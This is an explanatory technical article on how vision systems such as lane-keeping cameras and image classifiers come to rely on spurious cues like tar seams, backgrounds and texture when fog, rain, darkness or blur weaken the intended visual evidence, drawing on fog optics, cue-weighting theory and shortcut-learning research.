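# Reliance on Spurious Cues in Vision Systems When Visibility Is Poor

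## What counts as a spurious cue, and what poor visibility does to an image

Computer vision systems use camera images to answer questions about a scene, such as where a lane runs or which animal is in a photograph. Their designers expect each answer to rest on a particular part of the image, but a system can also reach the right answer by using something else that usually appears with that part. In good conditions, people may not notice. Degraded visibility is any condition that reduces the information about the scene reaching the sensor, such as fog, rain, snow, dust, darkness, glare, blur or a dirty lens. It can expose what the system relies on, because the part of the image that should determine the answer grows faint and the system may use whatever is left.

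A car with lane-keeping assistance, which finds the painted lane lines in a camera image and steers the car between them, might enter fog. The worn white line on the right would fade into the grey of the road, while a nearby tar seam, a strip of black sealant filling a long crack, would still show against the asphalt. Because the seam is about as wide as the line and points in nearly the same direction, the software could report it as the lane boundary, and the car would drift towards it.

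Separate sources document the parts of this case. The Leaf owner's manual (Nissan, 2023) lists "seams or lines remaining after road repair" among the road features that limit the car's steering assistance. Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* lists fog and low contrast between line and road among the conditions in which the system may not detect markings properly. In the Tesla Motors Club forum thread *Autopilot Weaves in lanes with tar road repairs*, a Model S owner describes the car weaving back and forth between the white line and a wavy line of tar. This is one driver's anecdote and doesn't involve fog, but it suggests that a seam can compete with paint even when the paint is visible.

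### Intended cues, lookalikes and context cues

The painted line is the intended cue, the part of the input that should decide the answer. The tar seam is a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies the right answer or resembles the intended cue but does not make the answer right.

Spurious cues come in two kinds. One kind, the lookalike, physically resembles the intended cue, as the seam does. Kia's manual describes markings on the road surface that "look like a lane marker" and that the camera detects by accident. A lookalike can even be real paint from a lane that no longer exists. Nissan's list also includes roads where discontinued lane markers are still detectable.

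A context cue is something that tends to occur with the target, such as the road beneath a car, but need not resemble it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, in which a neural network that seems to recognise cows perfectly well can fail on a cow on a beach because it learned to treat grass as a sign of "cow".

What counts as a lookalike depends on the task. *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026) describes a system for detecting cracks in road images. Its false alarms included painted road markings and oil stains, whose long or high-contrast shapes resembled cracks. Paint is therefore a lookalike in crack detection, though it is an intended cue in lane keeping. A feature's status can change even within one car. Honda's system detects the outer edge of the pavement as well as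 painted lines, so the road edge is an intended cue, yet Honda warns that the system can mistake kerbs and guard rails for white lines.

Shortcut learning means learning a decision rule that works on the training data but relies on a spurious cue. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. The experimenters meant the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures ruled out using position.

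Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define spurious correlation formally in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Each training image has a label y, such as "cow", and a spurious attribute a, such as grass. A spurious correlation is the association between y and a when a can also occur with a different label, such as y′, "sheep". A model that predicts "cow" from grass alone will correctly label cows in a meadow but will also label every sheep there "cow".

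This definition suits context cues better than lookalikes. A system can mistake a tar seam for a lane line even if the two never appeared near each other in training. It may have learned a rule such as "any long thin stripe is a lane line", which works on roads without seams and is a true shortcut. Or it may have learned the right rule, but the image was too poor to tell tar from paint. These two failures look the same from outside the car, but better training data might fix the first and could do little about the second.

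### Three errors behind one accuracy figure

If a lane detector gives the right answer in 80 of 100 foggy images, we know it made 20 errors but not what they were. The accuracy figure combines three things.

The system may simply miss the target. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed lane-keeping failures in production cars and found that faded markings and low contrast between line and pavement were among the main factors. In one recording, on a white road with white markings, lane detection failed and the car strayed 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, with nothing in the account to suggest that it was following something else.

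The system may also accept a lookalike as the target, as with the seam, or it may fill in the target from context or from a prior, meaning what it would predict before processing the image. Filling in requires no lookalike in the image. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep, and that some networks write plausible captions for images they have never processed.

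Accepting a lookalike and filling in both count as reliance on a spurious cue, while a miss is an ordinary loss of accuracy. The distinction matters because a system that finds no line can report that and hand control back to the driver. Wang and colleagues read such reports from the cars' internal data network, where a detection level of 0 means no line, 1 a clear line and 2 an ambiguous one. A missed line can show up as 0, but a tar seam that the software has accepted may well show up as 1, just as good paint would.

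A published accuracy figure can leave out false alarms caused by lookalikes. *Automated Vehicles and the Readiness of Western Australian roads (Phase 2)* (Elsegood, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2019) describes a road trial in which a car's lane departure warning sounded at 1,250 of 1,254 valid crossings of lane markings, or 99.7 per cent. At one site it also sounded on almost every run over dark "pseudo lines", such as black paint covering old markings. The researchers discussed these false alarms separately and excluded them from the 99.7 per cent because the car had not crossed a real line. The weather was dry throughout, so poor visibility cannot explain them.

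Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, by counting a lucky guess as a success. Wang and colleagues found that where lines disappear at ramps and merges, some cars keep reporting the correct line position, while others report nothing or pick up a different line. A car that stays correct without paint must be filling in the line from expectation. Filling in helps in that case but does harm when the road differs from the expected layout, and a test set of ordinary roads will contain few such cases.

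### What fog does to an image

Fog is the best understood of the conditions that degrade an image, and a short formula describes its main effect. *Into the Fog* (2024), a study of object tracking, attributes the model to Koschmieder and draws on later work by Middleton, McCartney, and Narasimhan and Nayar. For each pixel x:

I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x))

t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

Here I is the brightness the camera records and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. The transmission t is the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera without the fog scattering or absorbing it. A is the atmospheric light, the glow that fog adds when its droplets scatter daylight towards the camera. The distance from camera to object is d, in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger for thicker fog. In each pixel, fog therefore dims the object by the factor t and replaces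 the lost share with grey.

*UniSER* (2025), a paper on removing haze and similar effects from images, relates β to the visibility V given in a weather report by β = 3.912/V. The number 3.912 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.02, so V is the distance at which transmission falls to 2 per cent.

With a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.039 per metre. Transmission, t, is then 0.68 at 10 metres, 0.14 at 50 metres and 0.02 at 100 metres. In an invented example, asphalt in clear air has a brightness of 80 on a linear scale from 0 to 255, white paint 180 and a tar seam 40. Two points at the same distance receive the same added grey, which cancels on subtraction, so the difference between them is multiplied by t.

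| Distance | Transmission | Paint against asphalt | Seam against asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 m | 0.68 | 68 | 27 |
| 50 m | 0.14 | 14 | 6 |
| 100 m | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |

Near objects keep most of their contrast, while distant ones lose nearly all of it. Camera noise may hide a difference of two intensity levels.

The table shows that fog weakens the contrast of tar and paint by the same factor at any one distance, so the paint still stands out more, by 100 to 40. But fog weakens contrast more at greater distances. In fog, a seam at 10 metres differs from the asphalt by 27 levels, while the line at 50 metres, which a car needs in order to anticipate a bend, differs by 14. In clear air the distant line would have stood out far more than the nearby seam. So if a system chooses between them by contrast alone, it can choose the seam in fog only where the seam is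 closer than the stretch of line in question, or where wear and dirt had already weakened the paint.

Papers do not all define visibility the same way. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which adds artificial fog to clear street scenes, defines it as the distance at which transmission falls to 5 per cent, rather than 2. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) does the same. The formula becomes β = 2.996/V, and a visibility of 100 metres gives transmissions of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.05 at the same three distances. Under the 2 per cent definition, that fog would have a visibility of about 130 metres.

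Fog labels also vary. Meteorologists speak of fog once visibility drops below one kilometre, and *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses "heavy" for visibility of 300 to 500 metres. Even when visibility is 300 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps more than half of its contrast under either definition of visibility. A system that copes with this "heavy" fog has not been tested in fog nearly as dense as that in the table.

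In its usual form, the model assumes fog of even density and a constant atmospheric light, A. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* notes that the second assumption generally holds only by day. At night, street lamps and headlights illuminate the fog unevenly and create halos that a constant A cannot reproduce. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), which photographed images through a small chamber of theatrical fog, uses the formula as a physical motivation for its simulator and does not try to recover β from the real fog. This limited use seems appropriate because the formula gets the loss of contrast with distance broadly right but leaves out most of the false structure that real fog can create around lights.

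### How other conditions differ from fog

Fog in daylight mostly removes structure from an image. Several other conditions also add structure, which can include lookalikes that were not on the road before.

Darkness reduces the light that objects send to the camera, so the image gets darker and noise makes up more of it. Unlike the effect of fog, the effect of darkness does not necessarily worsen steadily with distance, because headlights and street lamps light some parts of the scene more than others. The construction-site dataset simulates night by changing illumination, colour balance, contrast and shadows together, and a hard-edged shadow can itself be mistaken for a line. However, night alone does not necessarily impair a lane camera. In the Australian trial, the warning system responded correctly at all 527 night crossings, on a highway with markings in very good condition.

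When glare from direct sun overexposes an image, paint and asphalt can both reach the highest value the sensor records, which erases the difference between them. Glare also adds structure to the image. *OpenLKA* (2025), which presents a dataset of lane-keeping drives, reports that intense sun creates strong reflections on pavement and markings, and that these can lead to inaccurate lane detections and erratic steering. Light can also scatter inside the lens and cause flare, which *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) simulates as an artefact that changes the brightness of pixels but not the geometry of the scene.

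Rain introduces sparse streaks, whereas fog and dust can shift colour, contrast and visibility across a whole scene, according to *CoRE-UIR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restoring degraded aerial images. On a road, the streaks may matter less than the water on the ground. Spray from other vehicles hides the lines, and a wet surface reflects lamps as long bright bands. During one downpour in *OpenLKA*, lane detection became very weak and the car ended up more than a metre to the right. That looks like a miss, although heavy rain also creates many features that could cause the other errors.

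Snow can cover a lane line completely, and improving the image cannot then recover it. Tyres also leave long dark tracks in the snow that run along the lane and look similar to a line. Acura lists obscured markings, vehicle tracks, reflected lights and spray together in its description of snowy and wet roads. Nissan says in its manual for the 2025 Leaf that the camera may fail to detect lane markers, or may detect them incorrectly, near sharply contrasting objects such as shadows, snow and water.

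Blur, from movement or poor focus, averages neighbouring pixels. It removes the smallest details first, whereas fog removes the most distant first. A line two pixels wide under a blur ten pixels wide keeps about a fifth of its contrast, while a field of grass that fills half the picture hardly changes. Blur therefore tends to preserve the broad regions of colour that serve as context cues. It adds little to the image, though movement can stretch a small bright lamp into a streak. Dirt on the lens or windscreen hides or softens one part of the image, and the smear stays in the same place as the scene moves.

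These conditions often occur together. On a wet road at night, the lane paint is dim and under water, while oncoming headlights reflect off the road in bright, narrow stripes along the lane. The camera image is then missing much of the intended cue and contains several lookalikes.

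## Why weak evidence gives other cues more influence

When fog obscures a lane line, a steering system may start to follow a tar seam that it ignored in clear weather, even though the seam is no easier to see. This can happen in three ways. The system may combine both features and give the line less weight because the line's position has become uncertain. It may keep its weights fixed, so that the fainter line adds less to the total. Or it may fall back on its prior expectation.

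### Weighting cues by their reliability

Suppose a system has several estimates of the same quantity, such as the position of the lane edge, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation s. Cue reliability is one divided by the variance of that error, or 1/s², so halving the error makes a cue four times as reliable. The best weighted average gives cue i the weight

w_i = (1/s_i²) / Σ_j (1/s_j²)

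where the sum runs over all the cues. "Best" means that the combined estimate has the smallest possible variance. The formula holds if the errors are independent and each averages out to zero. Because the weights always add up to one, a cue can gain weight without becoming any more precise, as long as the others get worse.

In an invented example, a car estimates where the lane edge is from a painted line, with an error of 5 cm, and from a tar seam that usually runs along the edge, with an error of 20 cm. The seam gets a weight of 0.06 in the combined estimate. Fog raises the line's error to 40 cm but hardly affects the seam, which is closer to the car, so the seam's weight rises to 0.80. If the seam veers off by 1 metre, it moves the estimated lane edge by 6 cm in clear air and 80 cm in fog.

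People combine their senses in much this way. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four volunteers to judge the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 mm tall, that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. Force-feedback devices produced the feel of the bar, and a three-dimensional pattern of dots produced its appearance. The experimenters could make vision less reliable, without affecting touch, by scattering the dots in depth.

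The researchers first measured each sense separately. The volunteers could detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch. By sight, the threshold was 4 per cent without noise and 20 per cent with the most noise. From these thresholds, the formula predicts a weight for vision of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

Ernst and Banks then presented bars whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, and asked the volunteers to compare them with bars that looked and felt the same height. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. Without noise, the volunteers' judgements mostly followed sight, and with heavy noise they mostly followed touch. The volunteers also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, as the formula predicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the volunteers' brains must have adjusted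 the weights within the one second that each bar was presented.

The brain could weight cues by their reliability without calculating variances. Ernst and Banks point out that the responses of neurons that prefer different heights could form a sharp peak when the image is clear and a broad hump when it is noisy. Multiplying this response by the response to touch gives a combined peak that lies closer to the sharper of the two. An artificial network could in principle do something similar, so a system with no explicit measure of noise might still reweight cues.

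The conflict in these trials never exceeded 11 per cent of the bar's height, and none of the volunteers noticed it. Ernst and Banks thought the brain might have ignored one sense if the conflict had been larger. A car could similarly ignore a seam that disagrees too much with the line, but fog also makes the disagreement harder to recognise. In the lane example, the two estimates typically differ by about 21 cm in clear air, so a gap of 1 metre is nearly five times the usual difference. In fog they typically differ by about 45 cm, so the same gap is only a little over twice the usual difference.

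### A classifier with fixed weights

A system can also change its answer without adjusting any weights. Consider a classifier that adds up evidence for an object and subtracts evidence from a conflicting cue:

Score = 4 × object − 1.5 × conflicting cue

A positive score means that the classifier answers according to the object. In clear air, both features have a strength of 1 and the score is 4 − 1.5 = +2.5. If the object is 50 metres away, the conflicting cue is 10 metres away, and fog reduces visibility to 100 metres, the object keeps 0.141 of its contrast and the cue keeps 0.676. The score becomes 4 × 0.141 − 1.5 × 0.676, or about −0.45, so the classifier now answers according to the cue, even though it still gives the object more than twice as much weight.

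The answer flips only if the fog weakens the object more than the cue. If both were 50 metres away, the score would be about +0.35, small but still positive. With these weights, the flip happens once the object's remaining contrast is less than 0.375 times the cue's. If the object is 40 metres farther away than the cue, that happens when visibility falls below about 160 metres. Weighting by reliability has the same property, because doubling every cue's error leaves the weights unchanged.

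Evidence for an object can be present inside a real network without determining its answer. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them into other scenes, and examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. In some of its errors, many patches still supported the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. A simple procedure that used the patches to re-rank the candidate answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points, though only on the images the researchers had analysed. The images were clear, so the study shows that a background can outweigh evidence for the object even when visibility is good.

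It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it reweights its cues or just receives less information from one of them. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. They gave each model an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one harder to read by adding blur and noise to the image or corrupting characters in the text.

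All six models in the main analysis tended to move away from the degraded source, though by uneven amounts. The shift is the change in average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. For charts paired with contradictory reports, Qwen2-VL-2B's median shift was 2.96 when the chart was degraded and 1.69 when the report was degraded. On arithmetic problems, where the image was only a picture of text, the same model's shifts were 0.06 for a degraded image and 1.19 for degraded text.

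A fixed classifier's answers would also shift away from a degraded source, so the direction of these shifts does not show that models reweight their sources. The unevenness of the shifts is more informative, because the contrast between charts and arithmetic remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of degradation reduced accuracy when a model had only that source. This is evidence against the simple rule that models weight each source by its reliability. But the adjustment used only three levels of degradation, and accuracy with a single source only roughly measures how much usable information that source contains.

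### When the prior decides

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change an expectation. For the question of whether a road has a painted edge line, it takes this form:

P(line | image) / P(no line | image) = [P(image | line) / P(image | no line)] × [P(line) / P(no line)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before the system processes the image. The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one answer explains the image than the other. In thick fog, a road with a line and a road without one produce nearly the same grey image. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the final odds are close to the prior odds.

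Suppose that 95 per cent of the roads a car uses have an edge line, which gives prior odds of 19 to 1, but the line on this road has worn away. In clear air, the image might be 100 times as likely without a line as with one. The odds of a line then fall to 0.19 to 1, a probability of 16 per cent, and the system correctly reports no line. In fog, the image might be only twice as likely without a line. The odds then fall only to 9.5 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent, and the system wrongly reports a line because most roads have one.

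In estimates of position, a prior can act as one more cue in the weighted average, with its own error. Ernst and Banks left this cue out of their model by assuming that all heights were equally likely beforehand. Priors can also concern speed, as when a driver judges it in fog. In a vision-language model, they can concern which words usually go together.

A fixed classifier can also have a prior, which is a constant added to its score. If the constant is −0.5, the earlier classifier scores +2.0 in clear air. When the object and the cue are both 50 metres away in the same fog, they lose contrast equally. The visible evidence then contributes only 0.35, so the total is about −0.15 and the answer flips. Damage to the whole image therefore gives the prior more influence, rather than favouring a surviving cue as uneven damage does.

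### When using another cue is rational

Following the seam in fog makes the system more accurate than ignoring it would, if the seam really does mark the lane edge with an error of 20 cm. The table gives the typical error of the combined estimate in the lane example, using the weights calculated above.

| Information used | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 5 cm | 40 cm |
| Line and seam, when the seam's error is 20 cm, as the system assumes | 4.9 cm | 18 cm |
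| Line and seam, when the seam's error is 100 cm but the system assumes 20 cm | 7.5 cm | 80 cm |

The benefit depends on the cues' errors being independent and on the system estimating each cue's reliability correctly. If one part of the software found the seam by its edges and another found it by its dark colour, for example, their errors would not be independent. Counting them as separate cues would raise the seam's total weight in fog from 0.80 to 0.89, even though the second detection would add no new information about the lane.

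A spurious cue violates the assumption about reliability. The independence assumption can still hold, because the seam's error may be unrelated to the line's. But the system takes its figure of 20 cm from roads where seams follow lanes and applies it to roads where they don't. If the error on those roads is 100 cm, the seam's correct weight in fog is 0.14, not 0.80. Even if a camera locates the seam to the nearest centimetre, the seam can be a poor guide to the lane edge.

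The error may also stay in the same direction for many metres on a given road. Averaging more video frames would then increase the system's confidence without reducing this error. The lane formula assumes that errors average to zero, which may be true across many roads but false on the one the car is using.

Here, the reliability of a context cue, such as grass for cows, means how strongly the cue indicates the target where the system is used, not in the training photographs.

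The last row of the table shows that misjudging the seam adds only 2.5 cm of error in clear air, compared with using the line alone, but 40 cm in fog. A test in good weather might therefore miss the mistake.

### How context helps people recognise degraded objects

In ordinary scenes, context is often a good guide to what an object is. The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* notes that people recognise a car on a road more easily than a car on a lake. Context can even let people recognise an object in its scene that they could not recognise by itself.

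A person who names an object correctly may have guessed it from the scene. Early experiments with line drawings found that people detected a fire hydrant in a street faster and more accurately than a sofa in a street. But according to *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, critics objected that these experiments ignored response bias. Someone who answers "hydrant" whenever they glimpse a street will often be right without seeing the hydrant any better. Other researchers had difficulty reproducing the effect, according to *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025). Later experiments asked people to type the object's name instead of choosing between fixed answers, but an educated guess can also be right in that task.

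*The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* describes brain-recording studies with degraded objects that people struggled to recognise in isolation but could recognise in a scene. When the scene was present, brain activity in response to the degraded object became more like the activity produced by a clear version, starting after about 300 milliseconds.

*Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* describes one such study, in which researchers trained a classifier to distinguish living from non-living things using people's brain activity in response to clear, isolated objects. They then tested it on activity in response to degraded objects. In brain areas that respond to objects, the classifier did better on degraded objects in scenes than the combined results for the object alone and the scene alone would predict. The scene therefore seems to affect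 how the brain processes the object, as well as offering a hint about what it is. *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* reports causal evidence for this, but its scenes gave information about both the object's real size and its likely category, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

Context should help most when the object itself provides the least information. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) tested this in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, using photographs of everyday objects in 55 categories. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and typed one word for the object inside a marked box. In some trials they saw the whole photograph, and in others only the contents of the box.

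For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels wide, people's accuracy was 14 per cent with the box alone and 4.7 times as high with the whole photograph. For the largest, it was 67 per cent with the box alone and only 1.1 times as high with the whole photograph. The researchers' neural network showed the same pattern, with ratios of 2.5 and 1.05, although they had trained it only on complete photographs and never on people's answers.

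Zhang and colleagues also blurred the surroundings while leaving the object sharp. A blur with a standard deviation of up to 8 pixels made no detectable difference to people's accuracy, while a blur of 32 pixels removed the benefit of context. For medium-sized objects, the same amount of blur reduced accuracy more when applied to the object than to the surroundings, even though the object covered far fewer pixels. This suggests that moderate blur over a whole image could make the object harder to recognize while leaving the scene useful. Fog can have a similar effect when it hides a distant object but leaves a nearby cue visible.

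When the researchers replaced the scene with a pattern that kept its low-level texture but not its recognisable content, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings at all.

### How context affects networks when objects are degraded

In *Context in object detection*, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) review more than 240 papers and conclude that context can help detectors in difficult conditions. They give the example of a keyboard in a poor image, which is hard to identify in isolation but easier when it lies in front of a monitor. They also warn that a detector using only the overall scene can make mistakes, because a dog, for example, may appear in a park or a bedroom.

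A more direct test compares noise on the object with noise on the whole image. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model LLaVA-7B whether an image contained a particular kind of object. The correct answer was "yes" for all of the roughly 1,000 images. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.84 when the images were clear, 0.09 when heavy random noise covered the whole image, and 0.35 when the same noise covered only the object. The intact surroundings seem to have made up for part of the lost information.

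This advantage did not appear under all conditions. With lighter noise, the model was slightly less likely to answer "yes" when only the object was noisy. With glass blur, which distorts an image as frosted glass does, there was little difference at any strength. Every image contained the object, so the test also counts a guess from context as a success. It cannot show how often intact surroundings would lead the model to report an absent object.

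*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) also varied how well the object fit the scene. The researchers replaced one object in each photograph with another that suited the scene to a greater or lesser degree, and asked six vision-language models to name it. With clear images, accuracy was about 0.8 for original objects and replacements of the same type, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for other replacements. Moderate noise on the object reduced accuracy to about 0.5 for originals and same-type replacements, and almost to zero for the others.

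The models may have named objects that the scene led them to expect, but this cannot fully explain the gap, which also appeared when noise covered the whole image. A closer study of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, gives better evidence. When noise covered the object, the model's correct answers were closer in meaning to the name of the scene than when the object was clear. This fits a shift towards context, although it may partly reflect which objects the model could still name correctly.

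### The cost of the wrong context

Context helps people recognise objects in ordinary scenes but can do harm when the scene does not match the object. Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into photographs from other categories. Both people and the neural network they tested recognised these objects less accurately than when shown only the contents of the object's bounding box, with no surroundings.

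Accuracy usually falls further the less the background suits the object. Bersch and colleagues ranked backgrounds by how similar their original object's class was to the pasted object's class, using the internal weights of ten trained classifiers to measure similarity. Across 35 models, accuracy was between 9 and 19 percentage points lower on the least similar backgrounds than on the most similar. For a smaller group of backgrounds, often places built or used by people, accuracy rose as similarity decreased. Six representative models also classified the missing object correctly in 13.3 per cent of pictures that showed only its background, compared with about 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

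None of those images were foggy or blurred, so the figures do not measure how much more a mismatch would hurt performance in poor visibility. They do show that many models use background information even when the object is clearly visible, so the background could still influence their predictions if the object became harder to see.

The wrong context can also make a detector miss an object rather than mislabel it. In *ContextShift* (2026), replacing the background with artificial patterns made object detectors miss more objects, though they still located the ones they found fairly accurately. Plain colours did the least harm and broad, blotchy noise did the most.

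Hiding a misleading scene should help, and Merlo and colleagues found that it did. For the objects that suited their scenes least, the vision-language models became steadily more accurate as noise covered more of the surrounding scene.

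## How training determines which cue a model uses

Gradient training sets a neural network's weights. For each batch of labelled images, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. This strengthens any feature that helps predict the labels, whether or not the designers meant the network to use it.

### Why training favours cues that are easy to extract

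Suppose a simple model tells two kinds of animal apart by adding up evidence from the animal's shape and from the background. Both cues are right in every training image, but the background signal is four times as strong because it fills more of the picture. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the background's weight grows four times as fast. Its contribution to the score, which is weight times strength, grows 16 times as fast. When the score is correct and training stops, the background supplies about 94 per cent of it. If a new image shows an animal against the wrong background, the model classifies the animal by the background and gets it wrong.

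These training images could not correct the model's reliance on the background, because the background always indicated the right label. If it sometimes indicated the wrong one, the model would still make errors on those images, and further training would shift weight towards shape. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested how far this correction goes in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

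One study used artificial data in which a core feature indicated the right label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut was equally reliable or less so. The researchers made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, in some runs to 64 times the strength of the core feature. Because some use of an informative shortcut is justified, they compared each model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Linear models stayed fairly close to that classifier. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied too heavily on the shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it more. When the shortcut was strong enough, networks preferred it even though it was less reliable than the core feature.

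A mathematical analysis in the same paper estimates roughly how much extra strength makes up for a feature's lower reliability. In a very wide network with one nonlinear layer, the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the feature's strength and μ is the distance of its class averages from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time has a μ of 0.67, so the less reliable feature has more influence once it is more than about 1.9 times as strong. Because the derivation uses several approximations, this ratio indicates only the direction of the effect in a real vision system.

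In images, a feature can be more available because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A standard image network favoured the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable indicator. They found a similar bias with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best classifier.

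Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. In Waterbirds, for example, most of the birds were land birds, and this imbalance became a shortcut of its own.

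### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence of a learned preference. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across a whole image, and ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers used software to repaint one picture with the surface patterns of another, producing images such as a cat with elephant skin. When people classified these images, 95.9 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, the figure was 22.1 per cent.

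Networks could do much of the original task using texture alone. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. On these images, the patch network reached only 10 per cent, while a full ResNet-50 reached 79 per cent. The ResNet-50's share of shape answers on the conflict images also rose to 81 per cent, which shows that it could learn to use shape, although training on ordinary photographs had not required it to.

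Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs also reduced errors on 13 of 15 kinds of image damage, including fog, although none of the 15 had been in the training set. However, a network trained only on repainted images was more vulnerable to blur than one trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers suggested that the repainted images contained too much fine detail and encouraged the network to use sharp edges.

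Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried less drastic changes to the training images. Blurring half of them raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5 to 25.2 per cent, and adding noise to half raised it to 30.7 per cent. Many training programs crop photographs at random, which can cut off an object's outline but leave plenty of its texture. With central crops instead, the share of shape answers was 28.4 per cent. Colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training together raised it to 62.2 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

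Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether "texture bias" is the right description in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainted images had the conflicting texture in the background as well as on the object, so it covered more area than the shape. The textures also contained colours and fragments of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

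Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they destroyed local shapes by cutting the image into a grid of small squares and shuffling them. People kept 76 per cent after the same shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62 per cent, so the weakness depended partly on training. However, the smoothing was incomplete. By the researchers' measure, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, so the network may have relied on texture more than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

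### Varying how often the texture matches the label

The texture experiments mostly compared one kind of training set with another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied the reliability of a spurious cue directly. They assigned a texture to each class and set the probability that an image carried its own class's texture. With ten classes, the texture gives no information about the label when this probability is 0.10, which is chance level, and always identifies the label when it is 1.

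They tested the resulting models on four sets of images. In the matched set, texture and object were related as they had been in training. In the conflict set, the two always indicated different classes. The texture-suppressed set left the object visible but reduced or removed the texture, while the object-suppressed set did the opposite. The two most important results come from the conflict set. Conflict accuracy is the share of images assigned the class indicated by the object, and the cue-choice rate is the share assigned the class indicated by the texture. These need not add up to 1, because a model can choose a third class.

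The researchers used two training methods, frozen probes and end-to-end training. A frozen probe is a simple classifier added to an existing network whose own weights stay fixed. It tests how easily a classifier can learn a shortcut from the features the network already extracts, but provides little evidence about how the network came to extract them. In end-to-end training, all the weights can change, so the experiment also covers how the features develop.

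The table gives the frozen-probe results for handwritten digits with textured strokes and for CIFAR-10 images (very small photographs of animals and vehicles) overlaid with textures. The digit figures are averages over ten sets of features, and the CIFAR-10 figures over seven.

| Match probability in training | Digits: conflict accuracy | Digits: cue-choice rate | CIFAR-10: conflict accuracy | CIFAR-10: cue-choice rate |
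|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0.589 | 0.051 | 0.569 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.090 | 0.552 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.183 |
| 0.75 | 0.383 | 0.313 | 0.449 | 0.293 |
| 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.114 | 0.855 |
| 1.00, degraded input | 0.038 | 0.796 | 0.056 | 0.773 |

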